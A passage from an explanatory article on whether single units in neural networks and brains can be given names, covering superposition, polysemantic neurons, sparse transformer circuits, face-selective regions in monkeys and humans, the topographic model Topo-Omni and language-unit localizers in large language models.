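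Larger networks have much more room for features. A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but according to AISafety.info it has roughly exp(Cn) that are nearly perpendicular, where C depends on how much overlap is acceptable. Two random directions in a residual stream of 4,096 units typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so one feature barely interferes with another. If 100 other features are present at full strength, their combined interference is about √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, which is still manageable. The exponential figure is a theoretical limit for storing features, and researchers don't know whether networks that must also compute with them come close to it.

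A shortage of units may not be the only reason some units represent more than one feature. AISafety.info also cites work on "incidental polysemanticity", which suggests that a network's random starting weights can lead two features to share a unit by chance.

### Why a unit's position means little

A brain atlas can give an area's coordinates because areas lie in roughly the same place in different people. The number of an artificial neuron, such as 379 in layer 3b, carries no such information. A feed-forward layer turns its input x into hidden units h, and then into an output y:

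h = f(Wx + b), y = Vh

W and V are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and f is a function that the layer applies to each hidden unit separately, such as one that replaces negative values with 0. Anyone can swap two hidden units by swapping their rows in W, their constants in b, and their columns in V. The final sum then adds the same products in a different order.

Suppose hidden unit 1 is 2x, hidden unit 2 is 3x, and the output is 5 times unit 1 plus 7 times unit 2. For x = 1, the output is 10 + 21 = 31. If the two units swap places and keep their output weights, unit 1 is 3x, unit 2 is 2x, and the output is 7 times unit 1 plus 5 times unit 2, which is still 21 + 10 = 31. A feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons, and the number of possible orders has more than 53,000 digits. Every order gives the same model. The coordinates of the residual stream can also swap places,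 provided that every block's weights change to match.

Reordering doesn't make the neurons arbitrary. Turning the directions by 45 degrees, as in the example with violins, does no harm in a space where the network only adds and multiplies, but it matters where the function f acts. If f replaces negative values with 0, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Turning (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which f leaves unchanged, and turning that back gives (1, −1), so the network would compute something different. For this reason, researchers call the hidden units a privileged basis, and a neuron is a better candidate for a name than a coordinate of the residual stream.

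Neurons can swap places freely only within the same part of a network, and these parts are the closest counterpart to the regions of a brain atlas. The most obvious such part is the layer, because layers run in a fixed order. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, and the later detectors build on the earlier ones. Some layers divide into parallel branches, which in InceptionV1 process image patches of different sizes. Others divide into experts, separate feed-forward networks of which only a few process any given token. The numbering of the experts is arbitrary, but each expert has its own fixed set of neurons.

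Engineers drew these borders before training the network, so units inside the same border may not share a function. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, trained a small network made of two groups of 100 neurons. Each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could have specialized in its own digit and sent the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

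The groups began to specialize, by two of three measures, only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them existed. The third measure rose more gradually but stayed low until the share fell to about 11%. With about 18% of the connections, the groups looked clearly separate on a wiring diagram but showed little or no specialization. The task was very simple, and large networks may behave differently. Still, researchers would have to test an expert's function before naming it, as they would for a brain region.

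A name for a kind of neuron, unlike a neuron's number, can carry over to another network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as in InceptionV1. They had to identify these detectors by testing neurons' responses, much as neuroscientists use a localizer to find a language patch in a new person.

### Newer labels and neurons that are easier to name

One response to polysemantic neurons is to give each neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list everything that might explain a neuron's top examples, split the list into simple conditions and group similar ones. It then rewrites each group's label several times, tracking how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. The table gives the range of averages across the four layers studied in each model.

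| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.56–0.59 |

The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. The number of meanings is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how finely the program divides its groups, and the method still starts from texts that strongly activate the neuron.

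Allowing several meanings also makes labels harder to test. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) has a language model compare two descriptions of a neuron and instructs it to accept a description if any one of its themes fits the example, without penalizing the others. This is fair to a polysemantic neuron, but it means that adding themes can help a description and can't count against it.

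*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a neuron into subunits. For each input that strongly excites a unit, it calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, then groups inputs with similar contributions. It creates a subunit for each group and divides the original weights among the subunits. If a unit has a weight of 2 from a fur detector and 3 from a wheel detector, one subunit might take the 2 and the other the 3. The subunits always sum to the original unit's input, so the network behaves exactly as before. In a neuron from DINOv2, an image model, the subunits responded to more coherent sets of images than the whole neuron did. This supports the idea that one neuron can combine separate computations, although the groups again come from the inputs that excite the unit most.

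A more radical approach is to train networks whose neurons are easier to name. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a feature over many neurons. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task alone. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

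One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit includes a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type from the classifier.

In another circuit, a unit's value represents how deeply a list is nested. The researchers saw that the unit averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, and predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail to close the outer list. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is strong evidence for the name, because no top example would have revealed the error.

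Some units in these models still have more than one meaning, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

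Ordinary models may also be easier to describe in terms of neurons than researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They ranked neurons using a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's answer. They then kept the top neurons and set the others to their average values. Keeping about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons preserved nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of that preference.

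Earlier studies had concluded that neurons were a poor basis for circuits, but many had measured the output of the feed-forward layer, after it mixes its hidden units. Measuring the hidden units themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This made them about as small as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for separating features in superposition.

The same researchers also asked a version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large contribution, picked out 23 with especially meaningful automatic labels and sorted them into six groups:

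| Group | Neurons | Some of the individual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Primarily Houston; various Texas locations |
| Texas | 2 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | The phrase "is" when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Strengthening or suppressing a whole group changed the model's top answer for every group except "State". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing only the neuron whose label mentions "is" and state capitals switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL, so whether a neuron's label predicts its effect seems to depend on the model, the task and how researchers choose the neuron.

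The group names describe the neurons' roles in this question better than their general behavior. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "Say Austin" neuron has a label about spelling. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons partly because their labels made sense, leaving 234 unnamed. A circuit can be compact even if all its neurons are polysemantic, since the test shows only that few neurons matter for this task, and the same neurons may do something else in other tasks.

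### Polysemantic units and mixed selectivity

Polysemantic units resemble the mouse neurons with mixed selectivity in that a single name predicts the response of either poorly, but a program that reads many of them together can often recover what is present. The methods for studying them are also similar. Olah and colleagues used drawn curves and rotated photographs, which come from research on animal vision.

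In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They found such neurons in every layer and compared them to groups of brain cells that process different kinds of word. But a neuron could be on the list for several kinds of word, and they tested only whether its counts differed from those expected by chance. Suppose the four kinds are equally common, and a neuron is among the most important in 290 cases with nouns, 250 with verbs and 230 each with adjectives and adverbs. It would pass the test, but calling it a "noun neuron" would be misleading because 71% of those cases don't involve nouns.

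The resemblance also doesn't show that brains and artificial networks mix signals for the same reason. Superposition lets a network represent more features than it has units, whereas Posani and colleagues analysed eight variables in thousands of neurons. The cortex has to represent far more than those eight variables, so it may still have too few neurons, but the recordings can't show whether it does. Superposition also works best when features rarely occur together, and every trial in the task had a block, a choice and an outcome.

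Linear and nonlinear mixing can have opposite effects. In the example with cats, cars and violins, the mixing is linear because each unit's response to two features is the sum of its responses to each. This mixing compresses three features into two dimensions. The nonlinear mixing that helps with the exclusive-or rule adds a dimension to the representation of two variables. Because f is nonlinear, a hidden unit in an artificial network can do either kind of mixing, so calling it polysemantic doesn't specify which.

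Researchers also judge the mixtures by different standards. The experimenters chose the mouse variables in advance, but people have to judge whether two features of an image are unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, allows that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural description in human terms. A unit that seems to respond to several unrelated things might be responding to one such concept.

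## The face area in the brain and in an artificial cortical sheet

One word rarely describes a single artificial neuron accurately. In the brain, the best candidates for a one-word name are the cells in face-selective regions, which neuroscientists first found with scanners and later sampled with electrodes. In 2026 researchers also reported a face region in an artificial network that they had trained so that neighboring units respond similarly.

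### From a preference to a face area

Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people as they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus responded significantly more to faces. That preference alone would be consistent with several names for the region, because the tissue might respond to anything human, to whatever attracts attention, or to the effort of telling apart similar members of one category.

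The researchers therefore marked the patch in each person and ran further tests on it. In five people, it responded more strongly to photographs of faces than to photographs of houses, and more strongly to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones. In another five, it responded more strongly to faces with the hair hidden than to human hands, whereas a region for anything human should have responded to hands too. The difference remained when participants had to match successive pictures, which made them attend to the hands and tell them apart. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that the region is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

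Electrical stimulation gave the name "face area" some causal support. In *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, Allison, Ginter and colleagues recorded from the surface of visual cortex in 24 patients. In small parts of the fusiform gyrus and the gyrus beside it, faces evoked an electrical signal that cars, butterflies and scrambled faces did not. Stimulating the same places often left patients briefly unable to name familiar faces. However, naming a face takes more than seeing it, so the current may have disrupted a later step.

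### Other objects in the same cortex

In 2001 Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, challenged the idea of a dedicated face area. They scanned six people who looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures. They compared patterns across voxels instead of average responses. An invented example with three voxels shows why that matters:

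| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| Scissors | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chairs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

This is a face area judged by its average responses, which are the same for scissors and chairs. But the patterns across its three voxels are opposite for scissors and chairs, so anyone who sees all three voxels can tell which object the person is looking at.

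The researchers split each person's scans into two halves. They counted a category as identified if its pattern in one half correlated better with its own pattern in the other half than with the pattern for a rival category. Across the object-responsive cortex, the method succeeded in 96% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing, and in 94% after the researchers removed every voxel that responded most to either of the two categories. Within the small region that responded most to faces, it succeeded in 83% and beat chance for every category except shoes.

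Haxby and colleagues concluded that the face area is part of a more extended representation of all objects. Their result shows that weak responses in the region carry information about things other than faces, but they did not test whether the rest of the brain uses this information. They also acknowledged that if the code is widely distributed, it is unclear how brain damage can impair the recognition of faces in particular.

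Pattern analysis may not be able to settle the dispute. Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network on six of the picture categories and analysed its object-encoding layer in the same way. The same network reproduced both Haxby's results and the contradictory results of Spiridon and Kanwisher, so one kind of brain could produce both.

Some researchers also object to the word "face". They hold that the area helps people tell apart individual members of any category they are expert in, and that it responds most to faces because nearly everyone is an expert on them. The comparison with hands does not rule this out, since few people are experts at telling hands apart.

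### Recording from the cells

A voxel that responds more to faces than to other things could contain only face cells, or a mixture of cells whose combined response is stronger for faces. Electrode studies of the monkey temporal lobe before 2006 suggested a mixture, because they found no region where more than 20% to 30% of cells were face-selective. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, suspected that the electrodes had missed the right place. They scanned two macaques, located the largest face-selective region in each, now called the middle face patch, and lowered electrodes into it.

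They recorded 405 cells while the monkeys viewed 96 pictures of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. For each cell they calculated a face-selectivity index:

FSI = (F − N) / (F + N)

The index is (F − N)/(F + N), where F is the mean response to faces and N is the mean response to everything else. A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces as to everything else scores (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3, which was the cut-off for counting a cell as face-selective. Of the visually responsive cells, 97% were face-selective. The average size of the index was 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, equivalent to ratios of about 19 to 1 and 14 to 1. The largest responses to other pictures were to round things, such as a clock and an apple.

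This is the strongest evidence that a region's name can accurately describe its individual neurons, but the 97% includes cells that faces suppressed. Without them, the figure is 90%. The 97% also excludes the fifth of recorded cells that responded to none of the 96 pictures. The researchers showed 14 of these cells other faces, such as side views or monkey faces, and nine responded. Because this test used only faces, it was much better suited to finding face cells than cells with some other preference.

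Other recordings gave broadly similar results. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that every visually responsive site in the face patches of two monkeys preferred faces to all other categories tested. Aparicio, Issa and DiCarlo (2016), in *Neurophysiological Organization of the Middle Face Patch in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, list later estimates of 94%, 90% and 82% for the middle patch, and one of only 42% from electrodes near its edge.

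Aparicio and his co-authors thought position might explain these differences, so they used X-rays to locate hundreds of recording sites in and around the patch. Near the centre, up to 93% of sites responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to other objects. The share fell gradually in every direction, with no sharp border, and the patch was at most about 6 millimetres across. Strongly face-selective sites were about 40 times as common inside it as outside. But neighbouring sites often differed greatly in selectivity. A cell's location in the patch is therefore good evidence that it prefers faces, but it doesn't reliably indicate how strong that preference is.

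The choice of measure also affects the count. Suppose a cell fires an average of 2 pulses for a face and 1 for anything else, with a spread of 2. It just passes the FSI cut-off, because the index ignores spread, but its d′ is only 0.5. Aparicio and colleagues counted more face-selective sites with the FSI than with a comparable d′. They also warn that d′ depends on how researchers measure the spread, because averaging the responses to repeated presentations of each picture before calculating the spread removes noise and makes the same cell look more selective.

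The label "face" leaves out how these cells respond to individual faces. Tsao's group wrote a program that used the activity of 94 cells in the middle patch to identify which face a monkey was viewing. It was right 74% of the time, against about 1% by chance, so the cells must respond differently to different faces. *Heterogeneous Redistribution of Facial Subcategory Information Within and Outside the Face-Selective Domain* (Miyakawa, Majima and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 60 temporal-lobe sites in each of two macaques. Activity that distinguished faces from other things formed a cluster, but activity that distinguished species, viewing angles or identities also appeared outside it, so the face region is not the only place that handles the details of faces.

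### Several kinds of content in one voxel

The human evidence looks more mixed. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) analysed scans of four people who each saw 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes. It used an algorithm that treats each voxel's response as a sum of contributions from a few dimensions, and it did not start from a list of categories. Each dimension has a strength in every photograph and a weight in every voxel, and neither can be negative. If a voxel has a weight of 3 for a "face" dimension and 1 for a "text" dimension, a photograph with strengths of 2 and 1 produces a response of 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

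Eight dimensions recurred in the face area of all four people. Volunteers looked at the photographs with the highest strengths on each dimension and suggested labels, and a program chose the labels that best fitted the full set. The labels included faces, groups of people, bodies, sports, animals, food and text. Together the eight dimensions accounted for about a third of the variation in the voxels' responses. The place area had 10 such dimensions and the body area had 20.

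Some of this variety could still fit the name, because photographs of sports contain people and photographs of animals usually contain animal faces. Food and text are harder to reconcile with it, although these dimensions were less consistent between participants than the face dimension.

The localizer had a lenient threshold, so weakly selective voxels might have supplied all the extra content. To check, van Dyck and colleagues compared each voxel's d′ for faces with a measure of how concentrated its weights were:

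s = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

Here x is the voxel's weights on the n dimensions. A voxel scores 1 if it has weight on only one of eight dimensions and 0 if its weights on all eight are equal. With weights of 3 for faces, 1 for bodies, 1 for animals and 0 for the rest, the score is (2.83 − 5/3.32)/1.83, or about 0.72.

If the most face-selective voxels responded to faces alone, d′ and s should rise together. Their correlation was only 0.23 in the face area, which was not quite significant, and about 0 in the body and place areas. Four people are too few to exclude a modest relationship in the face area, but highly face-selective voxels clearly also responded to the dimensions for bodies and animals.

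These results do not contradict the monkey recordings, because a voxel that responds to several kinds of content can consist of cells that each respond to one. The dimensions formed separate clusters inside the face area, which suggests that different groups of cells represent them. The pictures also differed, since Tsao's monkeys saw 96 pictures in six categories and van Dyck's participants saw thousands of cluttered scenes. Many researchers regard the middle face patch as the monkey counterpart of the human face area, but others dispute this. There is therefore excellent evidence that the name fits cells near the centre of one monkey patch. For the human area, it describes the tissue's main preference but not everything a voxel there responds to.

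### Laying a pretrained model out on a sheet

The monkeys' face cells lie next to each other without anyone having trained them to. Units in an ordinary artificial network have no neighbours, so a topographic model gives each unit a fixed position on a sheet and is trained to make nearby units respond alike. This part of the training stands in for the benefit of short wiring in the brain, where cells that exchange signals need shorter connections if they lie close together.

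The first models of this type dealt with vision. Lee and colleagues (2020) reproduced features of the monkey's face-processing network, and Margalit and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to early and later stages of visual cortex. In 2025, TopoLM and TopoNets applied the approach to language models. Each of these models worked with only one kind of input and gave every layer its own sheet, so a patch could not continue from one layer into the next.

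Topo-Omni, which AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, puts sight, sound and language on one sheet. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that accepts video, sound and text. It has a vision encoder and an audio encoder with 32 layers each, and a language module with 36 layers that combines their output. They then made these changes:

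1. After each layer, a table of weights converts the layer's numbers into an equally long list, and each number in that list has a fixed place on a small rectangular sheet.
2. A second table reverses the conversion and passes the result to the next layer.
3. The sheets of successive layers join end to end. The vision and audio sheets lie side by side, with the language sheet above them.

Each unit on the sheet is thus a weighted mixture of residual stream coordinates. Each mixture starts as almost exactly one coordinate and changes during training.

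The spatial loss is a penalty that training tries to reduce. For each pair of units i and j in a small neighbourhood, the researchers calculate the correlation of their responses, r, and their closeness on the sheet, c = 1/(1 + distance). Distance is the number of steps across or up, whichever is larger. The penalty is

L = ½ × (1 − correlation between the r values and the c values)

The penalty is 0 if similarity falls exactly in line with closeness, and 1 if the relationship is perfectly reversed. Suppose units P, Q and R sit in a row. The correlation between the responses of P and Q is 0.8, as it is for Q and R, while for P and R it is 0.2. The two adjacent pairs have a closeness of 1/2 and the outer pair 1/3, so the penalty is 0 because the more similar pairs are closer together. If Q and R swap places, the dissimilar pair P and R becomes adjacent, the correlation between similarity and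 closeness falls to −0.5, and the penalty rises to 0.75. Rearranging units can therefore lower the penalty without changing how any unit responds.

The researchers trained the model on 4,364 videos. To preserve its abilities, they also trained it to reproduce the captions that the original model had written for those videos. At each step they averaged the spatial loss over 100 neighbourhoods, multiplied it by 20 and added it to the caption loss. They supplied no brain data and no labels such as "face".

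### A face cluster of 339 units

To look for familiar regions, AlKhamissi and colleagues showed the model videos from a localizer designed for people and compared the model with scans of six participants. They used some of the runs to choose units and the others to measure those units' responses. For faces, they found a compact cluster of 339 units in the vision encoder. These units responded more to faces than to any other category, with a d′ of 0.36.

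The paper gives no formula for d′. Under the usual definition, and if a unit's responses to faces and to other things follow bell curves with equal spreads, the chance that a random face draws a stronger response than a random non-face is

P = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a d′ of 0.36, P is Φ(0.25), or 60%. Guessing gives 50%, and the cut-off of 1 that Sharma and colleagues use for face units in monkeys gives 76%. A typical unit in the cluster is therefore a poor detector of faces. If the researchers took the spread across units instead of across videos, the 60% would not describe a single unit at all.

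They compared responses to faces and to other categories across the cluster's 339 units and found t = 27.4. Dividing by √339 shows that the average difference was about 1.5 times its standard deviation across units. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 93% of the units respond more strongly to faces. The cluster therefore looks more like many units with weak preferences than a few highly selective units among unselective ones. The significance of the test is harder to judge because it treats the units as independent, although training had pushed neighbouring units to respond alike.

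That similarity also limits the benefit of pooling. If the 339 units fluctuated independently, their average would have a d′ of 0.36 × √339, or about 6.6. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair's fluctuations, it would be only 0.36/√0.50, or about 0.51. The smoothness that makes a unit's neighbours easier to predict therefore also reduces how much later layers gain by adding their responses together.

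The table lists the main clusters. The fourth column shows the result of the same calculation for each d′, and the last shows the correlation between the cluster's average responses to the ten stimulus types and those of the matching human region.

| Cluster | Units | d′ | Correct rankings | Match with human profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 339 | 0.36 | 60% | 0.88 |
| Objects | 301 | 0.14 | 54% | 0.89 |
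| Scenes | 353 | 0.21 | 56% | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Written words | 261 | 0.19 | 55% | 0.61 (not significant) |
| Bodies | 309 | 0.21 | 56% | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Language | 622 | 1.39 | 84% | – |
| Multiple demand | 586 | 0.54 | 65% | – |
| Theory of mind | 598 | 0.15 | 54% | – |

The researchers found the last three clusters by feeding text directly to the language module. Units in the language cluster separate sentences from lists of non-words well. The localizer for "theory of mind", which means reasoning about what others think, contrasts questions about false beliefs with questions about outdated photographs. The evidence for this label is weak. When the researchers mapped every unit on the sheet, none passed the statistical threshold of 0.001 for this contrast, so they relaxed it to 0.05.

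The model also developed smooth maps of preferred positions in the visual field and of preferred sound frequencies. Before mapping the visual field, however, the researchers blurred the activity on the sheet to imitate a scanner, which makes any map smoother. The maps lacked some features of real cortex, such as an orderly progression from low to high frequencies.

### How good is the match with the human face area?

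A correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence for the name than it appears, because two regions can reach such a figure by agreeing on one stimulus. Suppose each region responds to faces with a value of 10 and to nine other stimuli with values around 1, give or take 0.5, and the nine smaller values are unrelated across the two regions. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation is then about 0.97, but a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the ten responses, is about 0.27. The researchers picked both the cluster and the human region for their preference for faces, so agreement on that stimulus was likely from the start.

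The match for the face area was no longer significant when AlKhamissi and colleagues used rank correlations in a supplementary analysis. The test has little power with only ten stimuli, so this is weak evidence against the match. Still, it means the claim that the cluster shares the human area's wider profile lacks firm support.

The same analysis included a version of the model trained identically but without the spatial loss. Averaged over the regions, the rank correlation with the human profiles was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the version without the loss. Topo-Omni did better for faces, scenes and objects and worse for written words, bodies and speech. The two versions also predicted human responses to photographs almost equally well (0.742 and 0.740 for one part of the face area) and scored 43.8% and 43.7% on a general test of understanding images and sound.

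Without the spatial loss, the model had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, and their preferences were about as strong, but they were scattered over the sheet instead of forming large clusters. The selectivity therefore came from the pretrained model, and the spatial loss only gathered the selective units together. The difference in clustering was large for sights and sounds but much smaller for language, multiple demand and theory of mind, perhaps because the researchers trained the sheet on videos and tested these three with text.

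The cluster's location depends partly on where the researchers looked. After an initial analysis of the whole sheet, they restricted the search for visual regions to the vision encoder. Without that restriction, units selective for the visual categories also appeared in the language module. Neuroscientists apply similar restrictions, and the human scans also showed selective patches outside the visual system. The language module has to describe what a video shows, so a preference for faces there might have more to do with the word "face" than with seeing a face. If so, a unit could pass the face localizer and still not belong in a visual "face area".

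### Driving and suppressing the face units

AlKhamissi and colleagues next tested whether the model uses the cluster. They subtracted the units' average response to other categories from their average response to faces to get a "face direction". Adding this direction to the units' activity should make the model detect faces, and subtracting it should stop the model from detecting them.

Both predictions held. When the researchers pushed 15% of the face-selective units in the face direction, the model reported a face for nearly every video. Driving the other clusters had much weaker effects. When the researchers pushed the top 10% of the face-selective units the other way, the model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object units hardly affected faces. These results are much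 stronger evidence for the function in the cluster's name than the d′ of 0.36.

The researchers call the face units necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. But subtracting a direction from the units' activity can leave their other functions intact. Suppose two units respond to faces with (4, 4) and to cars with (3, −3), and a later layer detects cars by subtracting the second value from the first. Subtracting the face direction, (4, 4), turns the response to a face into (0, 0) and the response to a car into (−1, −7). The later layer still gets a difference of 6 for the car, so the model loses the face signal but can still detect cars. Setting both units to zero would remove both signals. The experiment therefore shows that these units carry a signal the model needs for faces, but polysemantic units could produce the same result.

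### What neighbours add to a name

The clustering of face cells in the brain is an observation that needs explaining, whereas similar units in Topo-Omni lie together because training rewarded them for it. The researchers did not choose which clusters would form, yet a general reward for smoothness was enough to gather face units into a compact patch. This does not show that the brain's patches arise in the same way. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that growth patterns, existing connections and what an animal sees probably also shape the cortex, and that their model cannot separate these influences.

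A unit's position on the sheet does help predict what it responds to. If the 20 units around it prefer faces, it probably does too, even if nobody has tested it. This is very useful in a brain, where electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells, but less useful in a network, where researchers can test every unit. Compact clusters also give researchers a target that resembles the area a surgeon or an electrode would affect. But researchers can also select such units with a localizer and suppress them wherever they lie, as AlKhamissi's group had already done with language units in ordinary models.

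Predicting regions nobody has found in people would be a stronger reason to build the sheet. To look for such regions, the researchers used another model to group two-second video segments by meaning, and used Topo-Omni's activity to decide how finely to divide the groups. They then compared brain activity during each group with activity during all the others, using scans of 83 people who had watched the same clips.

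One group, faces, served as a check. It activated part of the lower temporal lobe near the usual face area, though not exactly in it. Two other groups, animals and natural landscapes, activated parts of the prefrontal cortex, mostly on the right. The researchers presented these areas as previously undescribed networks for animals and nature.

The activity was statistically significant, but it is not enough to justify the names. All 135 animal segments came from a single clip, "planetearth", and all 105 landscape segments came from another, "mountainbike". Anything else that set one of these clips apart, such as its music, pace or suspense, could have produced the same activity, so for now "mountain-biking network" fits the scans as well as "landscape network". The researchers say the finding needs to be tested with new videos and new participants. They also note that the search could use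 a version of the model without topography, so even confirming a region would not show that the sheet was needed to find it.

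## A language network inside language models

Before building Topo-Omni, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for named networks in ordinary language models. In ten models, they set to zero the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with non-words, to test whether the models' language abilities depended on those units. They then ran SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which mainly test grammar, and GLUE, which tests understanding more broadly.

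Silencing the top 0.125% of a model's units (164 units in Llama-3-8B) lowered scores by 0.8 standard deviations, while silencing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, an intact model would outscore a model with its top units silenced 71% of the time, and a model with random units silenced 53% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

Silencing 1% of the units caused obvious damage when they were language units. Intact models continue "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and four of the five models in the published examples still did so after losing random units. After losing its language units, Llama-3.1 wrote "of An O of An O of", and Mistral repeated the word "fool".

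The units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic, computer code or random characters, which supports calling them "language" units. The ablation supports the name less well. People with damage to the language network can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't do any task given in words. The experiment shows that the models need these units, but not whether the units are a language network or a set that the models need for everything.

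Comparisons with aphasia also give little support to the idea that the localizer finds special units. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compared damaged models with people who have aphasia. In group totals, damaging random units matched the patients' errors as closely as damaging the same number of units chosen by a localizer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found that the circuits behind different types of aphasia overlapped heavily.

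### Could a few very large coordinates explain the damage?

The units in this language network are coordinates of the residual stream. A few coordinates, called outliers, have values up to 20 times as large as the others in their layer. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna and colleagues argue that the localizer may have selected these outliers because of their size. Zeroing them would break a model even if they had nothing to do with language.

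Other studies confirm that some outliers strongly affect a model's predictions. *BERT Busters* (2021) disabled the outlier coordinates in BERT, an older language model, by changing fewer than 0.001% of its weights. This made its predictions much worse, while disabling the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that zeroing the outliers in a model's last layer greatly changed its predictions, while zeroing random coordinates in that layer never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. However, a coordinate can be large without being important. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that the coordinates that dominate a common measure of similarity between words do not dominate the model's behaviour.

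The comparison with random units cannot rule out this explanation. If five of the 4,096 positions in Llama-3-8B's stream were outliers after every block, there would be 5 × 32 = 160 outlier units, almost enough to fill the top 0.125%, which is 164 units. A random sample of 164 units would contain none of these outliers about 82% of the time, so disabling the sampled units would usually do little harm.

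AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, so large values alone don't put a unit at the top of the list. Like d′, t divides a difference by a spread, and multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 multiplies both by 20 and leaves t unchanged. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* directly tests a similar localizer. Kryvosheieva and colleagues took a set of grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer on two separate halves of the material. If the localizer favoured outliers, it would have selected the same units both times. The two lists shared 1.03% of their units, and chance predicts 1%.

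An outlier could still have a real preference for sentences. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* found that outliers help models predict frequent words, which appear often in sentences and never in strings of non-words. If this explains the preference, the localizer worked correctly, but "common-word units" would be a better name. For now, outliers plausibly explain part of the damage, and comparing the language units with random units of similar size would help to settle whether they do.

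### Units for grammatical agreement

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also used localizers for functions much narrower than language. They took 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "these books" and "these book". In each of seven models, they selected the 1% of units that best distinguished the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones for each phenomenon.

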